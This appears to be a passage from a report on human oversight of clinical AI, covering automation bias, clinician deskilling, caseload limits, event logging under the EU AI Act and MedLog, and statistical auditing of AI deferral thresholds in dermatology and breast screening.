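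Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Kenya, collected better evidence. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes Penda's tool, AI Consult, which uses a language model to check the clinician's notes during a visit. A green tick means no concern, and a yellow bell offers advice that the clinician may open or ignore. A red alert is a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, though she can leave her decision unchanged.

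Penda randomly gave the tool to half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. For the others, the software ran silently and recorded the alerts they would have seen. Penda compared how often each group's visits ended with a red alert unresolved, which it called the "left in red" rate.

In the first month, clinicians who saw the alerts had only a slightly lower rate than those who saw nothing. Penda reviewed the red alerts and found them generally good, so poor advice was not the main reason for the small difference. Clinicians had to click on every red alert, but this requirement alone made little difference.

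Part of the trouble was technical. The software had become slow under heavy use, so advice arrived late. Some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicines, when reversing a decision was awkward. Testing before launch had found other faults, including too many red alerts about gaps in the patient's history and pop-ups that triggered more pop-ups when a clinician acknowledged them.

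Penda cut the tool's average response time to under three seconds, coached clinicians to write notes during the visit, and told each clinician their "left in red" rate and how it ranked against colleagues'. The rate fell substantially, but Penda made these changes close together, so their separate effects are unknown. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

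*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a later randomised trial at Penda's clinics, which enrolled 9,691 patients treated by 103 clinical officers. Epocrates reports that experts judged more than 90% of 1,000 high-severity alerts safe and appropriate, and that notes and treatment plans improved. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group, which is not a significant difference.

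Penda's remedy also carries a risk, because the "left in red" rate falls whenever a clinician follows the AI's advice, even when that advice is wrong. If up to a tenth of red alerts are inappropriate, rewarding clinicians for clearing them could reduce alert fatigue but increase automation bias. A service that copies the measure should also count how often clinicians change a correct decision after a wrong alert.

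### Losing the skill to work without AI

Two studies of colonoscopy have conflicting results on whether AI erodes doctors' skills. In both, software highlighted possible growths on the screen while the doctor examined the bowel.

Budzyń and colleagues studied colonoscopies that Polish endoscopists performed without AI, before and after their centres introduced AI in routine care. HMP Global Learning Network reports that the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of these examinations before AI was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The fall was 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

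The study was observational, and workload is an alternative explanation to loss of skill. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after AI was introduced, so doctors may have had less time or been more tired. Osmani also doubts that very experienced doctors could lose real skill in three months, and suggests they may only have changed their habits.

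*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports on 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 Norwegian doctors. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a growth of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
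| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After the AI was removed, neither group's rate of finding growths differed significantly from its starting rate. AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it, but there was no clear sign that they had learned anything lasting from it. A modest loss of skill remains possible. For experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes odds of finding a growth up to 24% lower than before, and three of the six found fewer growths at the end than at the start.

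Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing explains the difference. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegians had stopped. Any loss may therefore be temporary. This only partly reassures hospitals, because the AI is most likely to fail or need stopping while clinicians are using it every day. They would then have to work without it immediately, with a longer list.

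### Studies that varied workload or time pressure

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, varied time pressure. They asked 28 pathology professionals to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI estimate. In each round, a countdown limited them to 10 seconds per image for half of the images. The study counted a changed answer as automation bias if a wrong AI estimate led someone to abandon a correct judgement about whether tumour cells exceeded 25%, the level needed for one type of DNA test.

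| | No countdown | 10-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI (percentage points) | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with AI | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Correct judgements lost to wrong AI advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those 19 cases | 19.4 | 27.8 |
| Weight given to the AI (0 = ignored, 1 = adopted) | 0.48 | 0.54 |

In a study by Rosbach and colleagues, time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent, but the resulting errors were larger. With only 19 cases in each condition, they did not test that difference statistically. Participants also gave the AI slightly more weight under time pressure, and this increase was statistically significant.

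The same table has the best evidence that AI protects review under pressure. Pathologists who had 10 seconds and the AI's help were, on average, more accurate than those who had no countdown and no AI. But AI advice made decisions worse overall at the 25% threshold, where an error could lead to an unreliable DNA test. Wrong advice turned 38 correct judgements into wrong ones, while correct advice corrected only 29 wrong ones.

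Rosbach and colleagues note that time pressure in a laboratory usually comes from the number of cases, not from a countdown. A limit of ten seconds per image does not closely reproduce the pressure of the fourth hour of a long case list. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), a related pathology study, also reports lower confidence and heavier reliance on AI under time pressure. Rosbach and colleagues cite mixed findings from outside medicine, where people under time pressure relied more on automation in one study and less in another.

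Two studies of ordinary clinical work, neither involving modern AI, found that workload had less effect than expected. Ancker and colleagues (2017) analysed how 112 clinicians responded to computer reminders. Acceptance dropped by 30% for each additional reminder in a visit, and repeated reminders lowered it further, but there was no evidence that workload itself affected acceptance. A hospital may therefore improve responses to alerts more by removing repeats than by shortening clinics.

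Taylor-Phillips and colleagues (2016) ran a trial at 46 English breast screening centres, covering about 1.2 million women. Two people read each mammogram. In half of the batches, the second reader worked in reverse order so that, if attention faded towards the end of a batch, the two readers would not be tired for the same women. The centres detected cancer in 0.88% of women with the reversed order and 0.87% with the usual one. Either attention did not fade enough to matter, or changing the order did not help. These readers worked without AI, so the result may not carry over to someone confirming a long run of "benign" labels from an AI.

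AI can also protect review by reducing clinicians' workload, as it did in the MASAI breast screening trial. The benefit is lost if a department cuts its sessions in proportion to the time saved, because each reader is then as busy as before. AI can also add work. AuntMinnie reports that in the NHS reader study, the median reading time was 25 seconds for cases with no AI marks and 34 seconds for those with four or more.

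Other sources more often assume that workload impairs review than test whether it does, as in the legal analysis by Laux and Ruschemeier and the FDA's guidance on urgent decisions. An overloaded clinician very plausibly reviews less well, but none of these studies gives a number of cases per hour at which review of AI output becomes unsafe. A safety case that sets such a limit should describe it as a precaution.

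### Which remedies have evidence behind them

There is only weak evidence that clinicians follow wrong AI advice less often when they record their own answer before seeing the AI's. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports an experiment led by the radiologist Filippo Pesapane, in which six radiologists each read 200 mammograms. The researchers altered 30% of the AI's ratings by one category. When radiologists saw the AI's rating first, they followed the wrong advice in 65 of 180 altered cases (36.1%). When they gave their own rating first, they still changed from a correct rating to the AI's wrong one in 61 of 180 (33.9%).

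The two figures measure slightly different things. Some radiologists who saw the AI first would have made the same mistake alone, whereas those who answered first had already answered correctly. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which order mattered more, with physicians deferring noticeably more to an AI suggestion if they saw it before forming their own view. Recording the clinician's answer first is still worthwhile where time allows, partly because it shows afterwards which clinicians changed their minds, but it should not be the only control.

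Explanations did better in Pesapane's experiment. Radiologists followed wrong advice about half as often when the software added a heatmap of the areas that had influenced it, in 17.8% of cases when the AI came first and 17.2% when it came second. However, they always saw the heatmaps last, on their third reading of the same images. The researchers had also altered the AI's ratings, so if the heatmaps still reflected its original analysis, they may have exposed the false ratings by contradicting them. When a real system is wrong, its heatmap may look as convincing as its answer.

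The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong advice. In the Columbia research, physicians deferred especially strongly when a language model's explanation came first.

Designs that make the clinician compare alternatives look more promising. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviews two studies of this approach. In one, the software presented evidence for and against a diagnosis, which improved accuracy and helped clinicians judge when to trust the software. In the other, the software showed similar past cases, and accuracy rose without signs of complacency. The studies had only 10 and 16 participants, so the idea is worth piloting but not yet established.

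Better calibration can't make a confidence display warn the reader about a cancer that the AI rates as unremarkable. In the NHS reader study, the AI displayed marks and scores only for areas that scored at least 10 out of 100, so a cancer that scored lower would have had neither. On the skin pathway, a score of 0.1% beside a missed melanoma would probably make the second reader more confident in the wrong answer.

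One inexpensive measure is to tell the second reader whether a radiologist or an AI system made the first assessment. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) randomly varied which of the two read first and whether the second reader knew. Second readers corrected an error in 19.1% of cases when they knew and 13.6% when they did not. They were also about twice as likely to overturn a wrong opinion from the AI as one from a radiologist.

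That suggests healthy suspicion, but the suspicion mostly helped with false alarms. Across the whole experiment, first readers missed a cancer 52 times, and second readers caught 20 of those misses. Second readers also wrongly dismissed 13 cancers that the first reader had correctly marked, so the net gain was seven. The cases came from one centre, and cancer was far more common among them than in screening. One of the researchers works for the company that makes the AI.

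None of these experiments tested whether clinicians review better if they must give a reason for agreeing with the AI. Penda's experience with compulsory clicks suggests a tick box would achieve little. A short free-text reason might make a clinician think, but writing one takes time from the next case, and staff can paste the same sentence every time. A hospital could try this on a small share of cases before requiring it on all.

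### A session with 120 handoffs

The evidence for caps on caseload and for rotating staff between tasks is also thin, so a hospital has to start by calculating the time available for each case. Suppose a hospital sends 120 skin cases to one dermatologist in a four-hour session, which gives her two minutes for each. That looks generous compared with the 25 to 34 seconds the NHS readers spend on each mammogram, and a manager might conclude that she could take more cases.

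But the measured time comes from an experiment and covers only reading the image. The dermatologist also has to read the GP's letter and the patient's history, then record her decision. Some patients need a phone call or a colleague's opinion. She also can't concentrate for four hours without a break.

| Task | Time allowed | Total for 120 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Looking at the photographs | 30 seconds each | 60 minutes |
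| Letter and history | 45 seconds each | 90 minutes |
| Recording the decision | 30 seconds each | 60 minutes |
| Calls and second opinions | 5 minutes for 1 case in 10 | 60 minutes |
| Breaks | 10 minutes an hour | 40 minutes |
| Total | | 310 minutes |

The session is 240 minutes long, so she is 70 minutes short. Even if she didn't look at any photographs, she would finish 10 minutes late. She has to cut something, most likely the time she spends on photographs, because a missing letter or an unrecorded decision is easier for someone else to notice than a glance that was too short.

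On these figures, each case takes 135 seconds on average, including the calls. With 200 minutes left after breaks, the dermatologist can review 88 cases. The hospital could set that as the cap and pass the other 32 to a colleague. If the hospital runs five such sessions a week, 160 cases are left over, enough to fill nearly two more sessions.

The cap depends on the review times used to calculate it. Deferred cases may take longer than average because the AI has already removed the easy ones, and times measured on mammograms may not apply to dermatology photographs. Before it sets the cap, the hospital should time its own clinicians on its own deferred cases, with the interruptions of a normal day. It should also decide in advance who takes case 89, or the dermatologist will probably review it herself in whatever time is left.

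## Logging each handoff

If the dermatologist reviews case 89 at the end of a long session, the hospital can later find out how she reviewed it only if its software recorded the review at the time. Most hospitals already have a hazard log and an audit trail for their electronic patient records. Neither records the exchange between the AI and the clinician in a particular case, so the hospital also needs an event log.

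### Three kinds of record

| Record | What one entry describes | A question it can answer | A question it can't answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard log | A way the system could harm patients | Did the hospital foresee that a reviewer might accept a wrong "benign" label? | Did the reviewer look at this patient's photographs? |
| Audit trail | Something a user did in the patient record | Who opened this patient's file, and when? | What did the AI advise? |
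| AI event log | One run of the AI and what followed | Which software version scored the photograph, and who made the decision? | Was a second read an adequate control in the first place? |

A hospital updates its hazard log when it learns something about a risk, perhaps a few times a year. NHS England's *Clinical Safety* (2026), a standard for IT suppliers, asks for version control or timestamps so that a reviewer can follow each hazard from detection to monitoring. Those timestamps show when someone edited the entry but contain no information about individual patients.

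An audit trail records each action a user takes. Researchers have used these trails to study how clinicians work, but the trails do not capture the use of AI models, according to *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025). If a doctor opens a file and releases a discharge letter, the trail may look the same whether the AI labelled a patient's mole benign, labelled it suspicious or never ran.

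### What the AI Act requires

Of the UK, US and EU rules on medical AI, only the EU's AI Act has a general requirement for event logs. Manufacturers must design high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout each system's lifetime. The European Commission's *Article 12* specifies what the logs are for but doesn't list the fields to record. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes, follow the product after sale, and monitor its operation in use.

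The manufacturer must keep the logs it controls for at least six months, or longer if the intended purpose requires it, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. The European Commission's *Article 26* places the same duty on the hospital for the logs it controls. Other EU or national law can change the period. The logging duty for medical devices starts on 2 August 2028, the same date as the Act's other high-risk duties, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*.

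The six-month minimum for keeping logs is too short for skin cancer. In the NHS report on early DERM sites, patients brought lesions back an average of 16 months after the AI first assessed them. A hospital that kept logs for only six months would have deleted most of those records before anyone had a reason to look at them.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires logs for remote biometric identification to identify the people who verified each result. The Act has no such requirement for clinicians using medical devices. appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* recommends an inference log, which records each run of the model and can reveal inputs that cause unwanted behaviour.

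*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and errors do not satisfy Article 12 when people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from breakdowns in delegation and oversight. It proposes also recording each transfer of authority, each oversight checkpoint and who was responsible for the final decision. The argument has some force, since a hospital can hardly monitor a system in use without knowing what clinicians did with its results. But EU legislators required logs to identify the people who verify results only for biometric systems, so a manufacturer of clinical AI that logs only what the software does has a reasonable defence.

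The hospital's duty to keep logs may also be removed before it takes effect. Hospitals would lose it, along with the rest of Article 26 of the AI Act, if the EU treated medical devices as it has treated machinery. On 3 December 2026, the European Parliament's health committee voted on the reform of device law. That day TÜV-Verband, a German association of testing organisations, warned that exemptions from the Act and fewer independent tests could create new risks for patients. Its members have a commercial interest in testing, but the concern about exemptions applies to logs.

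### What applies until then

EU device law has no equivalent of Article 12. The MDR requires manufacturers to monitor devices after sale, which gives them a reason to keep logs, but it does not prescribe what the logs contain.

In the United States, the FDA's quality-system rules have followed the international standard ISO 13485 since February 2026. They require manufacturers to keep records of design, production and complaints, but not a log of every patient the device assesses. The rules do not cover hospitals that only use the device. Hospitals fall under the federal health privacy rules, known as HIPAA, which require audit controls that produce an ordinary audit trail for systems that hold patient data.

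US certification rules for electronic health records come closer to requiring a record of the clinician's response. Since January 2025, certified products have had to let users give feedback on decision support that is based on published evidence, and to export that feedback with the action taken, the user, the date and the location. This requirement doesn't cover predictive models, for which products must instead display background information, such as how the developer tested the model. In December 2025 the government proposed removing much of that display requirement, so a hospital should check which version is in force before relying on it.

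In England, the NHS Records Management Code of Practice generally keeps adult hospital records for eight years after the last entry, and cancer records for longer. A trust should state in its specification whether the event log counts as part of the patient's record. Otherwise the supplier may delete it on its own schedule.

Ordinary record-keeping duties should cover the clinician's final decision. But none of these rules explicitly requires a hospital to record when she opened an AI-deferred case, what the screen showed her, or what she thought before she saw the AI's output.

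### MedLog, a published protocol

MedLog is the closest thing to a ready-made event log. Noori and colleagues modelled it on syslog, a protocol that computer systems use to record events. MedLog creates one record each time a model runs, with nine fields: the header (times and an event number), the model, the user, the target (usually a patient), the inputs, the model's internal workings, the outputs, the outcomes and any feedback.

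The software writes the record in stages. It sends the first message when the model starts, so even a run that crashes is recorded. Later messages add the output, the feedback and the outcome under the same event number. This suits a handoff because the decision may take two days and the outcome may take years.

Noori and colleagues tested MedLog at four sites.

| Site | What the AI did | Patients | Records |
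|---|---|---|---|
| Bern | Warned of circulatory or respiratory failure in intensive care | 212 | 223,840 |
| Ho Chi Minh City | Predicted severe tetanus from a pulse sensor | 15 | 3,406 |
| San Diego | Answered questions about sepsis care for quality reports | 60 | 3,766 |
| New York | Predicted missed appointments | 791,319 | 2,914,264 |

In the Vietnamese pilot, the software marked an alert "handled" if the clinician interacted with it and "ignored" if not, and 1,105 of the records included a clinician's comments. Clinicians were more likely to ignore alerts for patients with the most severe tetanus. Noori and colleagues suggest that the clinicians may have been tired of alerts, unsure what the alerts meant, or already aware that the patient was very ill. The "ignored" label doesn't show which explanation applies, and only some of them would be a safety problem. The severity alerts went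 to a study doctor who was not treating the patient, so the pilot did not log a real clinical handoff.

Hospitals can already use the MedLog specification and code, but Noori and colleagues say common standards have yet to be agreed. A buyer can therefore ask a supplier for MedLog records, but not yet for a certificate of compliance.

### A minimum record for one handoff

MedLog has no field for the clinician's view before she sees the AI's output. Its output field holds what the model produced for users, which may differ from what the screen displayed. The record below adds fields for the clinician's initial view and for what the screen displayed.

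This example uses the invented hospital with the 0.2% threshold, where the woman's score of 3% sends her case to the duty dermatologist. The screen hides the AI's category until the dermatologist has entered her own view.

| Field | Why the hospital needs it | Entry in the invented record |
|---|---|---|
| Case | Links the AI's record to the patient's | Event 40718, shoulder, lesion 1 of 1 |
| Software and rule | Both can change without notice to the clinician | Version 4.1, defer at 0.2% or above, in force since 1 February 2027 |
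| Input quality | A poor input can produce a confident score | Two photographs, approved phone and lens, quality check passed |
| Output and score | Shows what the AI concluded | "Benign", risk 3.0% |
| Deferral reason | Shows which trigger worked | Risk at or above threshold |
| Recipient | Names a person, not a team | Dr A, duty dermatologist, sent 8 March 2027 at 10:12 |
| Displayed | The clinician can respond only to what she could see | Photographs, history and GP letter available; AI category shown at 17:51:11; score hidden |
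| Opened | Shows what she could not have read | Case opened 9 March at 17:51:05, first photograph at 17:51:07; second photograph and GP letter never opened |
| View before AI | Separates her judgement from the AI's | "Benign", 17:51:10 |
| View after AI | Shows whether the AI changed her mind | "Benign", 17:51:13 |
| Final action | Shows when the decision took effect | Discharge letter unlocked and sent, 17:51:14 |
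| Later outcome | Shows whether the decision was right | Melanoma at the same site, diagnosed at another hospital in May 2028 |

Input quality is simple to log for a photograph but harder for software that reads a patient's record, where the age of the data also matters. In Bern, the log showed that the AI gave lower risk scores when the last blood test was old. Among patients who went on to deteriorate within eight hours, the average score was 0.18 if the test was less than two hours old and 0.01 if it was more than 22 hours old. A doctor could have taken the falling score as a sign of recovery, and a deferral rule based on it would have stopped sending patients to a doctor when their last test was about a day old. An earlier test of the model had found only a minor effect, partly because it left out the time points where such measurements were missing.

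The Bern pilot also shows why the log should record both the rule in force and what the clinician saw. Of all the alarms, 16.5% came in the first hour after admission, when doctors were already paying close attention to the patient. The hospital stopped notifying doctors of these alarms. An auditor with only the scores could easily mistake a withheld alarm for one a doctor had ignored.

For a language model, the log's output field may need to record more than one answer. The San Diego system queried its model several times with the same question and used the majority answer. For 36.6% of patients, the model gave conflicting answers about whether the patient had already left the hospital. A log of only the majority answer would have omitted this disagreement, which is an obvious trigger for deferral.

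A handoff log needs to name the recipient, and an organisational chart is not a substitute. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* makes this point about oversight in general, and lists the named reviewer and the escalation route among the evidence a deployer should have.

The software has to capture some of these fields immediately. In *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on a European Commission discussion site, Phiri (2026) asks whether an organisation could show six months later what a clinician saw when she overrode the AI. Royce Priem replied that nobody can reconstruct what was on the screen, or whether the clinician could still intervene, unless a system recorded it at the time. Forum comments have no legal weight, but Priem's technical point is correct. In the invented record, the letter stayed locked until 17:51:14, so the dermatologist could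 still have stopped the discharge.

### How one missing field hides a rubber stamp

The invented record describes a rubber-stamped approval. The dermatologist committed to "benign" five seconds after opening the case. She never opened the second photograph or the GP's letter, which said the mole had doubled in size in two months.

If the software doesn't record what she opened, the remaining fields show that a dermatologist received the case, judged the mole benign before seeing the AI's label, and confirmed that judgement afterwards. This looks like strong evidence of an independent review. The time she recorded her first judgement doesn't show whether she examined the case, because she received it the day before and could have studied it for ten minutes before writing anything down.

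Other records from the same afternoon would give context. If this was her 103rd case in a session the hospital had capped at 88, the investigation should start with whoever assigned the extra cases.

### Opening time is a poor measure of attention

If a log shows that a clinician never opened a photograph, she can't have examined it, but a record that she opened it is weaker evidence that she did. If it was open for four minutes, she may have been studying it, answering the phone or talking to a colleague. A short viewing time is also ambiguous, because an experienced dermatologist may recognise a harmless mole in two seconds.

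Even eye tracking would not solve this, because the NHS mammogram readers missed more cancers when they used the AI, although they looked at the cancers almost as often as they did without it.

A minimum viewing time would make the figure even less useful, because staff would soon learn to leave cases open. If the clinician has to record her view before seeing the AI's output, she can't comply as easily by waiting, but she can still type "benign" every time. This step also takes time, and on the earlier figures, an extra ten seconds per case would reduce the number of cases she could review in a four-hour session from 88 to 82. A hospital that can't spare the time for every case could ask for a first view in a random share of them, as long as the clinician can't predict which.

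### Logs as staff surveillance

A record that shows when Dr A opened each photograph also shows how fast she works, and a manager under pressure may want to rank dermatologists by speed. Ranking them this way would punish careful reviewers and make the log less reliable.

The AI Act gives staff limited protection. Under Article 26, an employer must inform workers and their representatives before it uses a high-risk system at work, if they will be "subject to" that system. It is debatable whether a dermatologist is subject to software that assesses her patients. The duty applies more clearly if the hospital uses another AI tool to evaluate staff from the logs, because the Act lists monitoring workers' performance as a high-risk use. In the UK and the EU, the log is also the clinician's personal data, so data protection law requires a lawful and specific purpose for collecting it.

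A small patient safety team should be able to see individual records when a written condition is met, such as a missed cancer or a run of unopened photographs. Showing managers only team totals would be simpler, but totals could hide a clinician who never opens a photograph, which would put her patients at risk. The hospital should agree the conditions with staff representatives before launch and rule out using the log for productivity targets. The log can also help staff by showing that a mistake came at the end of a list too long to manage.

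### Patient privacy

Noori and colleagues suggest that a log can store references to clinical data instead of copies, which limits how much patient information a leak would expose. In Bern, each record pointed to entries in the hospital's database. But a reference is useful only while its target stays the same. The Bern hospital changed its data system in 2024 and had to remap the data for its AI. A log should therefore point to a fixed version of each photograph and letter, and someone should test old references after every system change.

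Detailed logs also create a security risk, because an attacker could use them to copy the model or work out whose data trained it. Noori and colleagues propose keeping detailed traces for pilots and major updates, then only for a sample of runs. That is reasonable for records of a model's internal workings, but the hospital should keep the basic record of every handoff. A skin service with 10,000 referrals a year would produce few records compared with the New York pilot, and a sample would probably leave out the case an investigator needs.

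### Records that someone else holds

If the AI runs on the manufacturer's servers, the manufacturer may hold the only record of the software version, the threshold and the score. The hospital holds the rest, including who opened the case and when the letter went out. The AI Act requires both the manufacturer and the hospital to keep the logs under their own control. The manufacturer's instructions must, where relevant, describe how the hospital can collect and store logs, but neither retention rule requires the manufacturer to give the hospital a copy of its logs.

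Hospitals can log part of each handoff themselves. MedLog can record what passes through the gateway between the hospital and the AI, without changes to the model. It can't record a threshold that the manufacturer applies on its own servers and never sends. The contract should therefore state which fields the manufacturer will supply and how quickly, and require both sides to use a shared event number. It should also guarantee access to these records after the contract ends, since a missed cancer may be discovered after the hospital has changed supplier.

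The outcome is the hardest field to fill. The New York pilot could compare its predictions with attendance at millions of appointments, but a patient with a missed melanoma may go to a different hospital two years later. Someone has to search cancer registers and other hospitals' records, then add the result to the original event. MedLog lets a hospital record how strong the link is between an event and an outcome, which helps when a later cancer may have been at a different site on the skin.

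An empty outcome field shouldn't count as a correct discharge. The record should state where the hospital searched and when, for example "no cancer found in the national register by March 2029".

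## Auditing whether the deferral point still holds

An event log protects patients only if someone compares it with the specification. An audit makes this comparison and also measures what the log can't show, such as how many patients with cancer are sent home by the AI. Auditors follow the steps in a fixed order because a failure at an early step undermines the later results. For example, if the software has applied the wrong threshold for six months, a low miss rate over that period is not evidence that the specified threshold is safe.

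| Step | What the auditor does | How often |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Rule | Compares the threshold and software version in force with the specification | Weekly, and after any change |
| 2. Routing | Accounts for every referral, and checks that deferred cases reached a clinician | Weekly |
| 3. Misses | Has clinicians re-examine a random sample of the AI's discharges | Continuously |
| 4. Reviewers | Tests them with blind reads and planted cases | Continuously |
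| 5. Groups | Compares results by skin type, age, site and camera | Quarterly |
| 6. Action | Applies the response that the specification sets for each failure | When a result crosses a limit |

The examples below use an invented skin service that receives 10,000 referrals a year. The AI discharges 5,000 of these patients on its own and defers the rest.

### The threshold in force

The auditor should read the threshold from the live system, because a configuration document records only the intended setting. If the threshold is 0.2%, a simple test is to submit two stored cases, one scoring 0.19% and the other 0.21%. The AI should discharge the first and defer the second.

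A threshold set to the correct value can still have the wrong effect on some machines. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, tested a commercial AI on 22,673 Swiss mammograms from three makes of machine. The AI scored each mammogram from 0 to 100, and a score of 23 or more counted as suspicious. This threshold flagged 23.5% of mammograms from the Siemens machines but only 5.0% from the Philips machines. The AI failed to flag 12 of the 33 cancers that radiologists had found on the Philips images, compared with two of 62 on the Siemens images and two of 20 on the GE images.

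A separate threshold for each machine helped, but the AI still missed eight of the 33 cancers imaged on Philips machines. Even that result may overstate the AI's performance, because the researchers chose the thresholds using the same images they tested them on. Blum and colleagues conclude that a service may have to stop using AI on some machines. An auditor should therefore check each machine's deferral rate separately.

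Thresholds also go out of date. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran Google's mammography AI at two London screening services, using a threshold set on older data and without letting the AI affect care. The AI recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. After about two weeks the team changed the threshold, and the AI's recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10.0%. The problem was the threshold, because the AI still ranked mammograms by risk as well as it had before.

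Some developers set the threshold separately for each hospital. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, the developer set it using 10,000 past cases from each of two NHS centres, and said it would do the same before any live use. A buyer should ask who will repeat that work when the hospital replaces an imaging machine.

### Accounting for every referral

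The next check is whether every referral is accounted for. If the service received 200 referrals last week, the patients the AI discharged, those it deferred, those who were excluded and those whose photographs were unusable should add up to 200. If they add up to 198, two patients are missing and someone has to find them.

This kind of gap can be large. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes a study at NHS Grampian in Scotland in which 29.1% of women's images never reached the AI. This happened because an old coding error ended the mammographer's computer session after 30 minutes of inactivity. Radiologists still read those images as usual. On a pathway where the AI decides which cases a clinician sees, the same error could leave some patients' images unread by either the AI or a clinician.

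Accuracy studies often leave such cases out. Earnshaw and colleagues, for example, excluded referrals whose AI report was missing from the hospital's system. That is reasonable for measuring how well the AI reads photographs, but an auditor of handoffs should look at those referrals first.

The auditor then checks the event log to confirm that a named clinician opened each deferred case before any letter went out. The equipment also needs checking. The manufacturer's routine audit of DERM found that staff had taken a small number of photographs with an unapproved lens, according to *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology*.

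### Sampling the AI's discharges

Most services far underestimate how many cases they must check to find the AI's misses. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of finding no misses in n checked cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%, which is about 3 ÷ n. To show that fewer than 0.2% of discharged patients have cancer, the service must check about 1,500 cases and find no misses. If it checks 10% of its 5,000 discharges a year, that takes three years, and longer if it finds a miss.

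| Misses found | Cases needed to show a rate below 0.2% | Years at 500 checks a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,500 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 2,370 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 3,150 | 6.3 |

A safe service can easily fail this test. If its true miss rate is 0.1%, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of completing 1,500 cases without a miss. The dermatologists who recheck the cases can also miss cancers. If they find 80% of them, 1,500 cases with no misses found show only that the miss rate is below 0.25%.

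Second readers at two hospitals reviewed 1,783 patients whom DERM's second version would have discharged, and the process found no cancers. This puts the upper bound on the rate of missed cancers at 0.17%, but hospital dermatologists investigated only the patients whom the second readers passed on, so any cancers the second readers missed might not have been found.

Samples that clinicians select can instead understate how reliable the AI's benign results are. Among the biopsied lesions that Earnshaw and colleagues analysed, DERM's negative predictive value was 85%, far below the 99.8% in NHS England's 2024 report. Dermatologists biopsy the lesions that worry them, so cancer is much more common in that group than among all the lesions the AI labels benign, a bias that random sampling avoids.

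The limit also has to specify which cancers count. *Real-world performance of a CE Class III Artificial Intelligence*, a poster of monitoring data by McLauchlan, Jacklin and colleagues from the manufacturer's staff, gives a negative predictive value of 99.9% for melanoma and 99.5% for all skin cancers. If the limit allowed 0.2% of negative results to be wrong, the tool would meet it for melanoma but not for all skin cancers.

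### A worked national audit

One hospital can't collect enough cases quickly, so a 2024 NHS England report on AI in dermatology, written by the consultancy Edge Health, proposes pooling cases across hospitals. In each audit, dermatologists would review 660 lesions (about 570 patients) that the AI had labelled benign, just as they would if the AI had called them high risk. Edge Health chose this sample size to give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in negative predictive value for melanoma from 99.8% to 99%. It then simulated how long larger falls would go unnoticed.

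| Time between audits | Days to notice a fall to 98% | Days to notice a fall to 97% | Days to notice a fall to 96% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 109 | 48 | 45 |
| 4 months | 174 | 74 | 64 |
| 6 months | 280 | 152 | 122 |

Edge Health suggests auditing every four months at first, then every six or twelve months. Each national audit would be cheap for the number of sites involved, at about £38,000, mostly for extra appointments and biopsies.

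However, the alarm in the simulation is too insensitive. It goes off only when the result is significantly worse than 99%, which takes 13 missed melanomas among the 660 lesions. At the AI's usual performance, the audit would find one or two. If the alarm instead compared the result with that usual performance, five missed melanomas would set it off, and only about 1% of audits would produce a false alarm. A service should also investigate each missed melanoma, even if the alarm does not go off.

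### A control chart for faster warning

Because misses are discovered so slowly, the service also needs a measure that responds within days. The share of cases that the AI defers is a good choice, since it can be calculated without waiting for a diagnosis. A control chart plots such a measure over time, with limits that it should rarely cross by chance.

The hypothetical service defers about half of its 200 weekly referrals, or about 100 a week. Chance alone makes the weekly count vary, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 7. The usual action limits are three standard deviations from the average, at 79 and 121 deferrals.

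```
Cases deferred, of 200
121 |- - - - - - - - - - - - - - - -  upper action limit
114 |
107 |          o       o
100 |--o-----------o----------------- average
 93 |      o               o
 86 |                          o
 79 |- - - - - - - - - - - - - - - -  lower action limit
 72 |                              X
Week   1   2   3   4   5   6   7   8
```

In week 8 the AI defers only 72 cases, which is outside these limits. A stable service would fall outside them by chance about once in seven years, so someone should investigate that day. The cause may be a new camera, a software update, or a GP practice that has started referring more harmless moles. With limits at two standard deviations, the service would have two or three false alarms a year, and staff might start to ignore them.

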